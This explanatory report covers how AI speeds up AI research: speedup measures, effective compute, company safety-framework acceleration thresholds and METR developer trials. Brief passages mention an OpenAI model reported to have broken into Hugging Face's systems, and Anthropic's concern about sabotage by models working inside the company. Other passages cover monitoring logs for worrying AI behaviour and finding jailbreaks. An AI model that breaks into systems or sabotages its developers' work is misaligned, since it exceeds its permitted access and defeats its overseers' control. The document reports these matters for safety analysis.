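# How Much AI Speeds Up AI Research: Estimates, Forecasts and Safety Thresholds

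## What does it mean to say that AI speeds up AI research?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems more capable, cheaper to run or safer. The companies that build the most advanced models now use those models in this work, mainly to write and run software. Estimates of how much faster AI improves as a result vary widely, partly because people use "speedup" for several different quantities.

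*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into a repeating cycle of four stages: researchers think of ideas and choose among them, design experiments, run them, and analyse the results, which suggest further ideas. Designing an experiment mostly means writing code and assembling data. Running one takes computing power ("compute"), which teams within a company compete for. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a typical month in which one large training run, the process that turns data into a finished model, occupies most of a company's chips. Teams share the remaining chips to test their ideas on small models first, and the ideas that work go into a large run. Staff also evaluate each new model to measure what it can do and check for dangerous abilities.

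AI helps with some parts of this work much more than with others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps on their own, succeeded at tasks inside the company. They succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the software that runs finished models. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI says people remain central to the process. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that choosing which experiments to run is harder to hand over to AI than coding them, because it is easier to check whether code works than whether a choice was wise. But Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two research ideas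 would score better on standard tests.

### Task speedup, researcher uplift and progress speedup

Task speedup is how many times faster someone finishes a given piece of work with AI than without it. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output, including the parts of the job that AI does not help with. Progress speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities improve with AI help than without it. Task speedup can be large while progress speedup is small, as a hypothetical laboratory shows.

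Researchers at a hypothetical laboratory work 40 hours a week. They spend 16 hours writing code and 24 on everything else, such as reading, planning and arguing about results. After the laboratory adopts a coding agent, they write code eight times faster, so the task speedup for coding is 8.

With AI, a researcher's 16 hours of weekly coding take two, so she can do her old 40-hour week's work in 26 hours, about 1.5 times as fast. That is a lower bound on her uplift, because she can also shift time towards the tasks AI has sped up most. If she still codes for 16 hours a week, she produces code that would once have taken 128 hours, plus her usual 24 hours of other work. Without AI, all of this would have taken 152 hours, or 3.8 times as long as her 40-hour week. That ratio overstates her uplift, because she would not have written much of that code if it had taken eight times as long.

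METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, shows that the gain in value lies between two such figures if people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps them (METR, 2026). METR's staff use the term "Cadillac task" for a job that someone does only because AI has made it quick. Suppose the uplift in the invented laboratory is 2.

Doubling the useful labour will not double the rate at which better methods arrive, because the laboratory has no more chips than before and the extra experiments wait in a queue. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked five AI researchers about a scenario of heavy automation, and most named the running time of experiments as the main limit on faster progress. If better methods arrive 1.4 times as fast, overall progress speeds up by less, because better methods account for only about half of the laboratory's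 progress in an ordinary year. The other half comes from more and better chips for the large training runs, and the coding agent does not make those arrive any sooner. The eightfold task speedup therefore produces a progress speedup of only 1.2, which is half of 1.4 plus half of 1.

The figures of 1.4 and one half are assumptions, and other assumptions give larger results. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR started from the report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that its contributors were producing eight times as much code per day as before. Under his assumptions, this corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 2.8 and a speedup of about 1.8 for research and development as a whole. Ryan Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* gives a rougher guess that AI as useful as having every employee work three times faster makes overall progress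 about 1.6 times faster.

Authors also differ in what they count as progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland use an "AI R&D progress multiplier", the number of weeks of work without recent AI that would equal one week with it. Their multiplier covers only algorithms and leaves out growth in compute. In the invented laboratory, it would be 1.4, while the progress speedup is 1.2. They guess that AI that could make coding about 100 times faster would give a multiplier of about 5.

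### Effective compute and the logarithmic scale

A claim that progress is running 1.2 times or twice as fast needs a unit of progress. The usual unit is effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Growth in effective compute between two models is how many times more compute a team would need to match the newer model using only the older model's methods. In an example from METR, a later model uses twice the compute of an earlier one, and its algorithms need half as much compute to reach the same performance, so effective compute has grown fourfold.

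*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies three long-running trends to estimate the normal rate of growth. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. The product is 11.25 times a year, which the paper rounds down to 10. It warns that each factor is uncertain and that the true rate may well be higher.

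Because the gains multiply, researchers plot them on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase is a step of the same length. An ordinary year is one step. Two ordinary years are two steps, and they raise effective compute 10 × 10 = 100 times. A company that doubles its rate of progress takes both steps in a single year, so its effective compute grows 100 times in that year, and not 20 times. Growth of 20 times would be only about 1.3 times the ordinary rate, since 10 to the power 1.3 is roughly 20. The invented laboratory, at 1.2 times the ordinary rate, would see growth of about 16 times. (Its even split between chips and methods also comes from this scale: in the estimate by Genewein and colleagues, chips and spending supply a little over half of the yearly step and algorithms a little under half.)

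It is easy to misjudge how much exponential growth has sped up. METR tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Its older estimate had the horizon doubling every seven months, which multiplies it by about 3.3 each year. After METR revised the estimate in 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at 10 times a year. Although 10 is about three times 3.3, the rate had slightly less than doubled, because growth at twice the old rate would multiply the horizon by 3.3 × 3.3, or about 11, each year.

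Effective compute is hard to measure because no single test fairly compares models of very different ability. Someone has to judge when two models perform equally well. In a survey of forecasters, METR left this to an imaginary panel of experts who would weigh the models' economic value. Researchers also don't know whether each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of ability. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that steady exponential growth in effective compute brings only linear growth in what models can do.

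### Acceleration and attribution

Acceleration is a rise in the rate of AI progress compared with an earlier period, whatever its cause. Progress speedup is how much faster AI progress is now than it would be if researchers had no AI help. Records can show acceleration, but nobody can observe how fast progress would be without that help. Authors also disagree about which AI systems to remove from the comparison. Greenblatt lets researchers keep the systems that were public in January 2023, while Kokotajlo and Lifland remove those from after 2024.

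Suppose the invented laboratory progresses at twice its old rate in its second year. It also bought chips faster than usual and hired more staff, and those changes alone would have taken it to 1.5 times the old rate. The progress speedup from AI is then 2 divided by 1.5, or about 1.3. Attribution means separating the effect of AI assistance from the effects of compute, staff, data or new ideas, and it is usually harder than detecting the acceleration. METR addressed both detection and attribution in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and that most of the rise was due to AI, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

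AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI's contribution to research. *METR Time Horizons* links the faster growth in time horizons to a surge in spending on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and projects that growth will slow once that training takes up a sizeable part of compute budgets.

It is also possible to underestimate AI's contribution. If good ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory might need more and more AI help just to keep its old pace. Suppose its rate of progress stayed level but would have fallen to 0.8 of the old rate without AI. AI then gives a progress speedup of 1.25, even though the records show no acceleration. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the general point that a growing share of automated research may be needed just to maintain the current rate.

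### Why the pace matters for safety

Testing a model and fixing the problems found both take time. If effective compute grows tenfold in six months instead of twelve, a company has half as long to examine each tenfold step before the next. Reviewers also have more to check. Chan and colleagues point out that automated researchers produce more code and experiments per week than people do, that any single decision to build a new model may cover a larger jump in ability, and that governments and other institutions do not speed up along with the laboratories. They also see benefits, since AI can help check AI and leaves detailed logs of its work.

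A further worry is feedback, in which each generation of models helps to build the next one sooner. Such feedback is common in technology. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for the case where AI can keep speeding up its own progress without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. This requires the help from each generation to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. They roughly estimate that feedback is currently below that level but rising.

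To prepare for such dangers, several companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies that tie protective measures, such as tighter security or limits on a model's use, to stated levels of danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Most such efforts are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law.

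A framework's triggers for AI research can be capability thresholds or acceleration thresholds. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, such as replace a junior researcher. A company can check this by giving the model a junior researcher's work. An acceleration threshold depends on how fast AI is progressing, such as making two years of past progress in one year. To check this, a company needs a record of progress over many months. If its rule counts only acceleration caused by AI, the company also has to work out how much of the acceleration AI caused.

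A company can cross either threshold without crossing the other. The hypothetical laboratory might have a model as good as any junior researcher but, because it lacks chips, progress only 1.2 times as fast as it otherwise would. A rival with weaker models might double its pace by buying a lot of hardware.

### Forecasts and confidence intervals

Most figures in this field come with a statement of uncertainty. One form is a probabilistic forecast, which gives the chance of an outcome. In August 2025 METR published a small survey of eight experts and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events. Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would mean a tripling of the rate. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among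 the superforecasters. A single outcome cannot prove a 20% forecast right or wrong, but a long series of forecasts can be tested, because about a fifth of the events that someone gives a 20% chance should happen.

A confidence interval is a range around a measured estimate that allows for chance variation in the sample. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. METR (2026) reports two rounds of an experiment that measured how long software developers took to complete tasks with and without AI. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. Later, a subset of the same developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The second interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no effect or a slight slowdown, although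 the best estimate is a speedup.

An interval of this sort accounts only for chance, not for bias from studying unrepresentative people or tasks. METR suspects that its later round has this bias, and that the true speedup could be much higher among the developers and tasks that dropped out of the experiment.

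## What do company safety frameworks say about acceleration?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have both capability thresholds and acceleration thresholds for AI that automates AI research or speeds it up. They disagree about how large a speedup should count and what to compare it with. Anthropic has revised its wording three times since March 2025, partly because earlier versions were ambiguous.

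### Anthropic's two levels of 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) has two levels for AI research, where the previous version had one. A model reaches AI R&D-4 if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It reaches AI R&D-5 if it can dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the growth in effective compute.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept both levels. It defines a dramatic acceleration as two years of average progress in one year, based on the average from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that the compute used to train leading models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year in that period, while better algorithms added a factor of 2.8 and improvements made after the main training run added a factor of 3. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 35 a year.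 Two years of such progress multiply it by about 1,200, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000.

The factor of 3 for later improvements is an informal estimate, and it has a large effect on the total. Without it, growth would be about 12-fold a year, close to the rate that Genewein and colleagues use, and about 140-fold over two years. A year's growth can therefore be compared with the figure of 1,000 only if it includes the later improvements too. If they are left out, a doubling of the pace would look like a rise of about 40%.

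AI R&D-5 was nominally about what a model could cause, but its test measured only growth in the effective compute of the world's most capable model, regardless of who built it. Under a literal reading, Anthropic could have crossed the threshold because a rival bought more chips. The test also covered projected growth, so Anthropic did not have to wait for a full year of data.

Anthropic tied each level to its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are numbered sets of protections. At AI R&D-4, it had to meet its ASL-3 security standard, which aims to stop non-state attackers from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also had to write a case identifying the main risks from models that pursue unintended goals and explaining how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. The written case mattered more than the security because Anthropic thought the main danger at this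 level was sabotage by models working inside the company. At AI R&D-5, it had to meet at least the ASL-4 security standard, which aims to stop theft by states, and it expected to need a written case as well.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic also had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was below it. Anthropic (2026) concluded on 10 February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, the entry-level researcher threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Although it had concluded that the model was below the threshold, Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

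### The rewrite of 2026

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. In a post about version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave two main reasons that bear on thresholds: preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, and a single company might be unable to put some of the strictest protections in place.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a single threshold for AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic's examples of these fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. The policy has no separate level for AI that can do the work of an entry-level researcher.

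The threshold covers research outside AI in principle, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. It expects current models to be strongest in AI research, finds that field easier to assess, and argues that faster AI progress could soon bring on the dangers in other fields. A model that doubled the pace of weapons research but did little for AI research would therefore fit the threshold's description without meeting Anthropic's working test.

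That working test was whether a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. In the previous section's invented laboratory, researcher uplift was 2 and progress speedup was 1.2, so the laboratory would have crossed the threshold if the test measured researcher productivity but fallen far short if it measured the rate of progress.

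Anthropic chose the more demanding reading in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April and specifies double the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities". In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth in a year.

Anthropic presented version 3.1 as mostly a clarification, but it did more than choose between two readings. It replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research. This could raise the threshold if progress without AI help would now be faster than in those years (because of heavier spending, for instance), or lower it if progress would be slower (because good ideas had become harder to find). Version 3.1 also added a requirement about the cause of the acceleration, and allowed the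 same threshold to be met in a second way, by having models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff.

### Anthropic's current test

Versions 3.2 and 3.3 left this threshold alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, changed it again. Anthropic now considers the threshold met in either of two situations:

- **Substitution:** Its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.
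- **Acceleration:** Anthropic observes or expects double the baseline rate of progress, it is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The threshold for the acceleration test is twice a baseline rate. The baseline is now either the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions or the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster.

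With this change, AI cannot meet the requirement merely by keeping progress from slowing. Suppose the invented laboratory once improved its models at a rate of 1 for several generations without AI. Ideas have since become harder to find, so it would now manage only 0.5 without AI, but with AI it still progresses at 1. Its progress speedup is 2, which would satisfy the doubling requirement in version 3.1. Under version 3.4, the laboratory would need a rate of 2, twice its fastest observed rate without AI.

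Anthropic says in the changelog that it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps making AI progress faster. If AI only offsets a slowdown, the pace may well stay level. This is a reasonable argument about the danger of a runaway process, but a company could depend on AI for half its progress, and face all the difficulties of overseeing that work, without reaching the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in the same note that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

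The current wording still leaves room for disagreement about how to count extra chips. In the earlier example of attribution, the laboratory progressed at twice its old rate, and more chips and staff alone would have brought it to 1.5 times. If the expected rate without AI includes the extra chips and staff, the threshold is 3 times the old rate and the laboratory is well short. If Anthropic instead projects the old trend, the pace has doubled, and someone has to decide whether AI accounts for a "substantial" part of the doubling when it supplied half of the increase. Anthropic specifically warns against counting acceleration that comes from headcount or compute, which suggests that the baseline may be a projected trend, since a full estimate of progress without AI would already include those factors.

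In version 3.4, AI has to be a plausible cause of the doubling, while further acceleration has to seem likely. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could lead" to further acceleration, so version 3.4 is stricter on that point too.

Forecasts count toward meeting the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had earlier found it plausible that the company crossed the threshold by July.

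### What Anthropic has to do

For this threshold Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its plans are to:

- complete ambitious "moonshot" projects in security, aimed at the best-resourced attackers in the world;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or by AI systems;
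- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by studying their internal workings and partly by testing whether its audits can catch problems;
- become better at finding jailbreaks, which are ways round a model's safeguards, than the participants in its established bug bounty programmes, who earn rewards for finding them;
- publish risk reports on all of this, subject to review by at least one outside party.

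Crossing the threshold does not trigger most of this work. Anthropic describes the list as a summary of commitments it makes elsewhere, and it had launched the security projects by April 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed the jailbreak goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with its bug bounties for biological weapons safeguards.

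Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, the model counts as "highly capable", and an outside organisation must review any risk report on it that has significant redactions. The reviewer sees a nearly unredacted version and publishes its comments.

The label also helps determine when Anthropic promises to slow down. If Anthropic has a model with this label, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race with a competitor whose safety measures are weak or unknown, although Anthropic says it may still pause.

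The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer should be able to argue that neither the most capable states nor its own employees, including the chief executive, could misuse its models or steal their weights in a way that makes catastrophe significantly more likely. It should also be able to show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these standards unilaterally.

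In 2025, Anthropic's policy required the company to have security against state attackers at AI R&D-5. The current policy instead recommends this security for everyone, which substantially weakens what Anthropic must do at roughly the same level of acceleration. In exchange, the public gets regular risk reports and a more explicit account of which protections Anthropic thinks it can deliver by itself.

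### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a category for AI self-improvement with two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good assistant with the skills of a mid-career research engineer, compared with how they worked in 2024. This describes the model's usefulness to researchers, not the pace of progress. The invented laboratory could plausibly reach High at a progress speedup of 1.2.

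A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level, which stands for fully automated AI research, if it meets either of two criteria. The first, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is that the model can work as a research scientist of superhuman skill. The second, a lagging indicator, is that it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this rate for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take about four weeks at that rate.

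Measured in effective compute, OpenAI's fivefold threshold is far more than two and a half times as demanding as Anthropic's twofold one. If effective compute grows 10-fold in an ordinary year, it grows 100-fold in a year at double the rate and 100,000-fold at five times the rate. OpenAI's threshold also requires the pace to be sustained, which delays action. Six months at five times the 2024 rate produces as much progress as two and a half years at the 2024 rate. The critical essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* estimates that about three years' worth could accumulate before OpenAI had to act.

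The essay also objects that OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months", and gives no way to judge when progress across two releases is equivalent. These criticisms of the rate are fair, but they apply less to the ability, since OpenAI could in principle recognise a superhuman research scientist before any generation arrived faster. OpenAI would have to make that judgement itself, though, and according to the essay, outside evaluators assessed GPT-5.5 in the other categories but not in self-improvement.

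At the High level, OpenAI must apply stronger security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, judges that this is early enough, because models below High are not dangerous in this category. The commentary also points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what protections it would require at the Critical level. The framework called for a halt to further development until OpenAI specified them.

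OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed in August that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had, and set out stronger safeguards for releasing the model. A Critical finding on self-improvement might likewise lead OpenAI to pause development while it writes a standard, then resume once it meets that standard.

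*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds the company first outlined in 2023. OpenAI still applied the existing framework to Astra in September, and its announcements that summer were more about cybersecurity, monitoring and containment than about the definition of self-improvement.

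### Google DeepMind's separate levels

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, sets separate levels for accelerating and automating machine learning research. The company reaches the acceleration level when it has used a model to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that tries to improve AI, at roughly the same cost.

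Under the acceleration level, the faster pace must come from the use of AI, but the level gives no number for "substantially" and no dates for the historical rate. It also refers to acceleration that has already happened, so a forecast would not be enough. It is easier to imagine a test for the automation level, but because the wording is "any team", a model that could replace most teams but not the best one would not meet it.

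Google DeepMind recommends stronger security for automation (level 4) than for acceleration (level 3), on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Before releasing a model that reaches either threshold, it reviews a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. For machine learning research, it extends this review to large-scale use inside the company, where the research would take place.

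The company says neither level had been reached by the autumn of 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, reports that the company says this in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests.

### The thresholds side by side

The table leaves out wording differences that do not affect what would trigger each threshold. A dash means the column does not apply to a test of ability.

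| Threshold | Quantity measured | Baseline | Factor | Must AI be the cause? | Do forecasts count? | Measures required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2, AI R&D-4 | Ability to do a junior researcher's work | Entry-level remote researcher | – | – | – | ASL-3 security; written case on unintended goals |
| Anthropic 2.2, AI R&D-5 | Effective compute of the world's best model | Average for 2018–2024 | 2 | In the name of the level, not in the test | Yes | At least ASL-4 security; written case expected |
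| Anthropic 3.4, substitution | Ability to replace all research staff | Current staff, within five times the cost | – | – | – | Company plans; outside review of heavily redacted reports; delays in some competitive situations |
| Anthropic 3.4, acceleration | Progress in aggregate capabilities | Faster of the expected and best observed rates without AI | 2 | Plausibly, for a substantial part | Yes | Same as for substitution |
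| OpenAI, High | Usefulness to researchers | Researchers in 2024 | One skilled assistant each | Yes | Not stated | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical ability | Skill as a research scientist | Human scientists | – | – | – | Halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical rate | Time per model generation | Progress in 2024 | 5, for several months | Yes | No | Same as for the Critical ability |
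| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Rate of AI progress | Historical rates, no dates given | "Substantial" | Yes | No | RAND level 3 security; safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability to do any AI team's work | Google team, at similar cost | – | – | – | RAND level 4 security; safety case |

The same year of progress could therefore put Anthropic over its threshold and leave OpenAI far below its own, while it would be unclear whether Google DeepMind had crossed its threshold. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026) argue that such differences make it hard for outsiders to compare companies or check whether one has crossed a threshold, and they propose a common minimum.

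### California and the European Union

The law does little to narrow these differences. California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced models to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risks from using the models inside the company, but lets them choose their own thresholds. Anterola and colleagues summarise the law's definition of catastrophic risk as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Doubling the pace of AI progress might make such a harm more likely, but is not itself a harm of that kind.

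The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, also asks for a published framework. Signatories divide each major risk into tiers, which they must define by what models can do. They may add other measures, so they could include an acceleration threshold but do not have to. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles its legal duties in California and Europe through separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework.

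## Can experiments and staff surveys measure the speedup?

Most direct evidence about AI's effect on research concerns how much faster individuals work. Simply comparing staff who use AI heavily with staff who don't can mislead, because heavy users may already be faster programmers and people tend to use AI on tasks that suit it. A randomised trial avoids both problems by randomly assigning when someone may use AI.

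### How a trial works

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with volunteers who maintain large open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use generative AI on each task. Where it was allowed, they could choose any AI tool or none, and where it wasn't, they could still use a search engine. After doing the work and making any changes another developer requested in review, they reported the total time.

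The result is the percentage change in time, calculated by dividing the average time with AI allowed by the average time with AI forbidden, then subtracting one. If jobs take half as long with AI, the change is −50% and the task speedup is 2. The researchers also used the developers' forecasts to adjust for difficulty, since random assignment could by chance put more of the hard jobs in one group.

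The developers had to list their jobs before the coin flip. Earlier field experiments had found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%, but they measured output in lines of code, saved changes or proposed changes. AI can raise all of these without getting more done, for instance by writing longer code that does the same thing. (Inferences from code volume have the same weakness. Kwa, for example, has to assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.) Other experiments gave everyone a set exercise. One found a 56% speedup, but the exercise was to build a very basic web server, which probably resembled a lot of the code in the AI's training data.

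### The slowdown of early 2025

Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks for the METR trial between February and June 2025, averaging two hours each. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

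Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning researchers a cut of 38%.

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80. The task speedup they perceived was therefore 1.25, about 1.5 times the measured 0.84.

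Becker and colleagues looked at 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence against six, and could not tell for the other ten. Many of the contributing factors were specific to the setting. They warned that the result did not show that AI was useless in other settings, or that later models would fail to help the same developers.

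Those models are long out of date. In its *Progress Report* (2026), covering December 2025 to February 2026, METR judged that newer ones were already speeding developers up, so the slowdown is no guide to the tools of late 2026. The developers' mistaken belief is still relevant, because every survey of AI's benefits asks people to make the same kind of judgement.

### Developers who would not work without AI

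METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) gave separate estimates for the two groups:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
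| 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals include zero, but METR believes developers were getting more help from AI than in early 2025. It bases this partly on conversations with the developers and partly on several faults in the trial, most of which would make AI look less useful than it was.

One fault was that the developers who refused to take part were probably those who expected the most from AI. By late 2025 many developers were using coding agents every day, and more of them than before were unwilling to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline.

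Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI cuts six of them to 90 minutes and the other four to 20, so the average time falls from 100 minutes to 62, a saving of 38%. But if the developer is unwilling to do the last four by hand and leaves them out, the trial will show a saving of only 10%. It will still use a fair coin flip to assign tasks, but will include only the tasks on which AI helps least.

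Other developers submitted tasks but left some unfinished when they were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of these. This is a different problem because it undoes the randomisation, so the finished tasks in the two groups are no longer comparable. If developers mostly gave up on the longest tasks, the remaining tasks done without AI would look quick, and AI would again look less useful.

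Agents also made it hard to say how long a task had taken. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, the agent works for 45 minutes, and she then spends 5 minutes checking the result. The task takes an hour from start to finish, the same as it would have taken by hand. If she does two such tasks one after the other, AI saves her no time.

But she can start the second agent while the first is working and finish both tasks in 70 minutes instead of 120, which makes her 1.7 times as fast. If she records the time from start to finish, each task still takes an hour and the gain doesn't show up. If she records only the minutes she spent on each task, she reports 15 minutes for each and AI seems to have made her four times as fast. Developers told METR that they found it hard to report their time for this reason. A trial that has people do one task at a time would miss the gain.

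Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed when they used AI, for instance in how much testing or documentation they added. Comparing how long tasks took doesn't account for these differences.

METR considers its estimates likely lower bounds on AI's benefit to these developers, and only very weak evidence of how much that benefit has grown. The selection seems to have affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. But the heaviest users of AI were among the developers left out, and they may be the best guide to what happens inside AI companies.

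METR considered several other designs. One was to pay people more to take part in shorter, more intensive experiments. Another was to assign AI use by person instead of by task, so that each participant always used AI or never did. This would stop participants from holding back individual tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the results would be less precise.

### A trial that compares two models

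Another option was to give everyone the same task. METR tried this in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, so nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing AI model further training, run as fast as possible.

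People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Participants could not choose tasks that suited them, and the experiment measured how fast the script ran rather than how productive they felt. People who refuse to work without AI could also take part if they accepted whichever model they were given.

The figure of 1.8 compares a newer model with an older one, so it does not measure how much either helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 made no difference to people's speed on this task, Fable 5 would make them 1.8 times as fast as they would be alone. If Opus 4.6 made them 1.5 times as fast, Fable 5 would make them 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 times as fast. The pilot measured hours saved, not how much better the final scripts were. A script gets harder to improve as it gets faster, so cutting the hours by a factor of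 1.8 need not mean a script that runs 1.8 times as fast.

The larger limitation is that the pilot used only one task, which suits AI unusually well. An agent can change the script, time it, and try again, whereas someone deciding which experiment is worth running may wait weeks to find out if they were right. More participants would make the figure of 1.8 more precise but would not show whether it holds for other research. METR published the pilot as an unpolished note about a method, and the method looks useful. Repeating the pilot with each new model could show how much each generation adds, until participants run out of ways to speed up the script.

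### What people say about their own work

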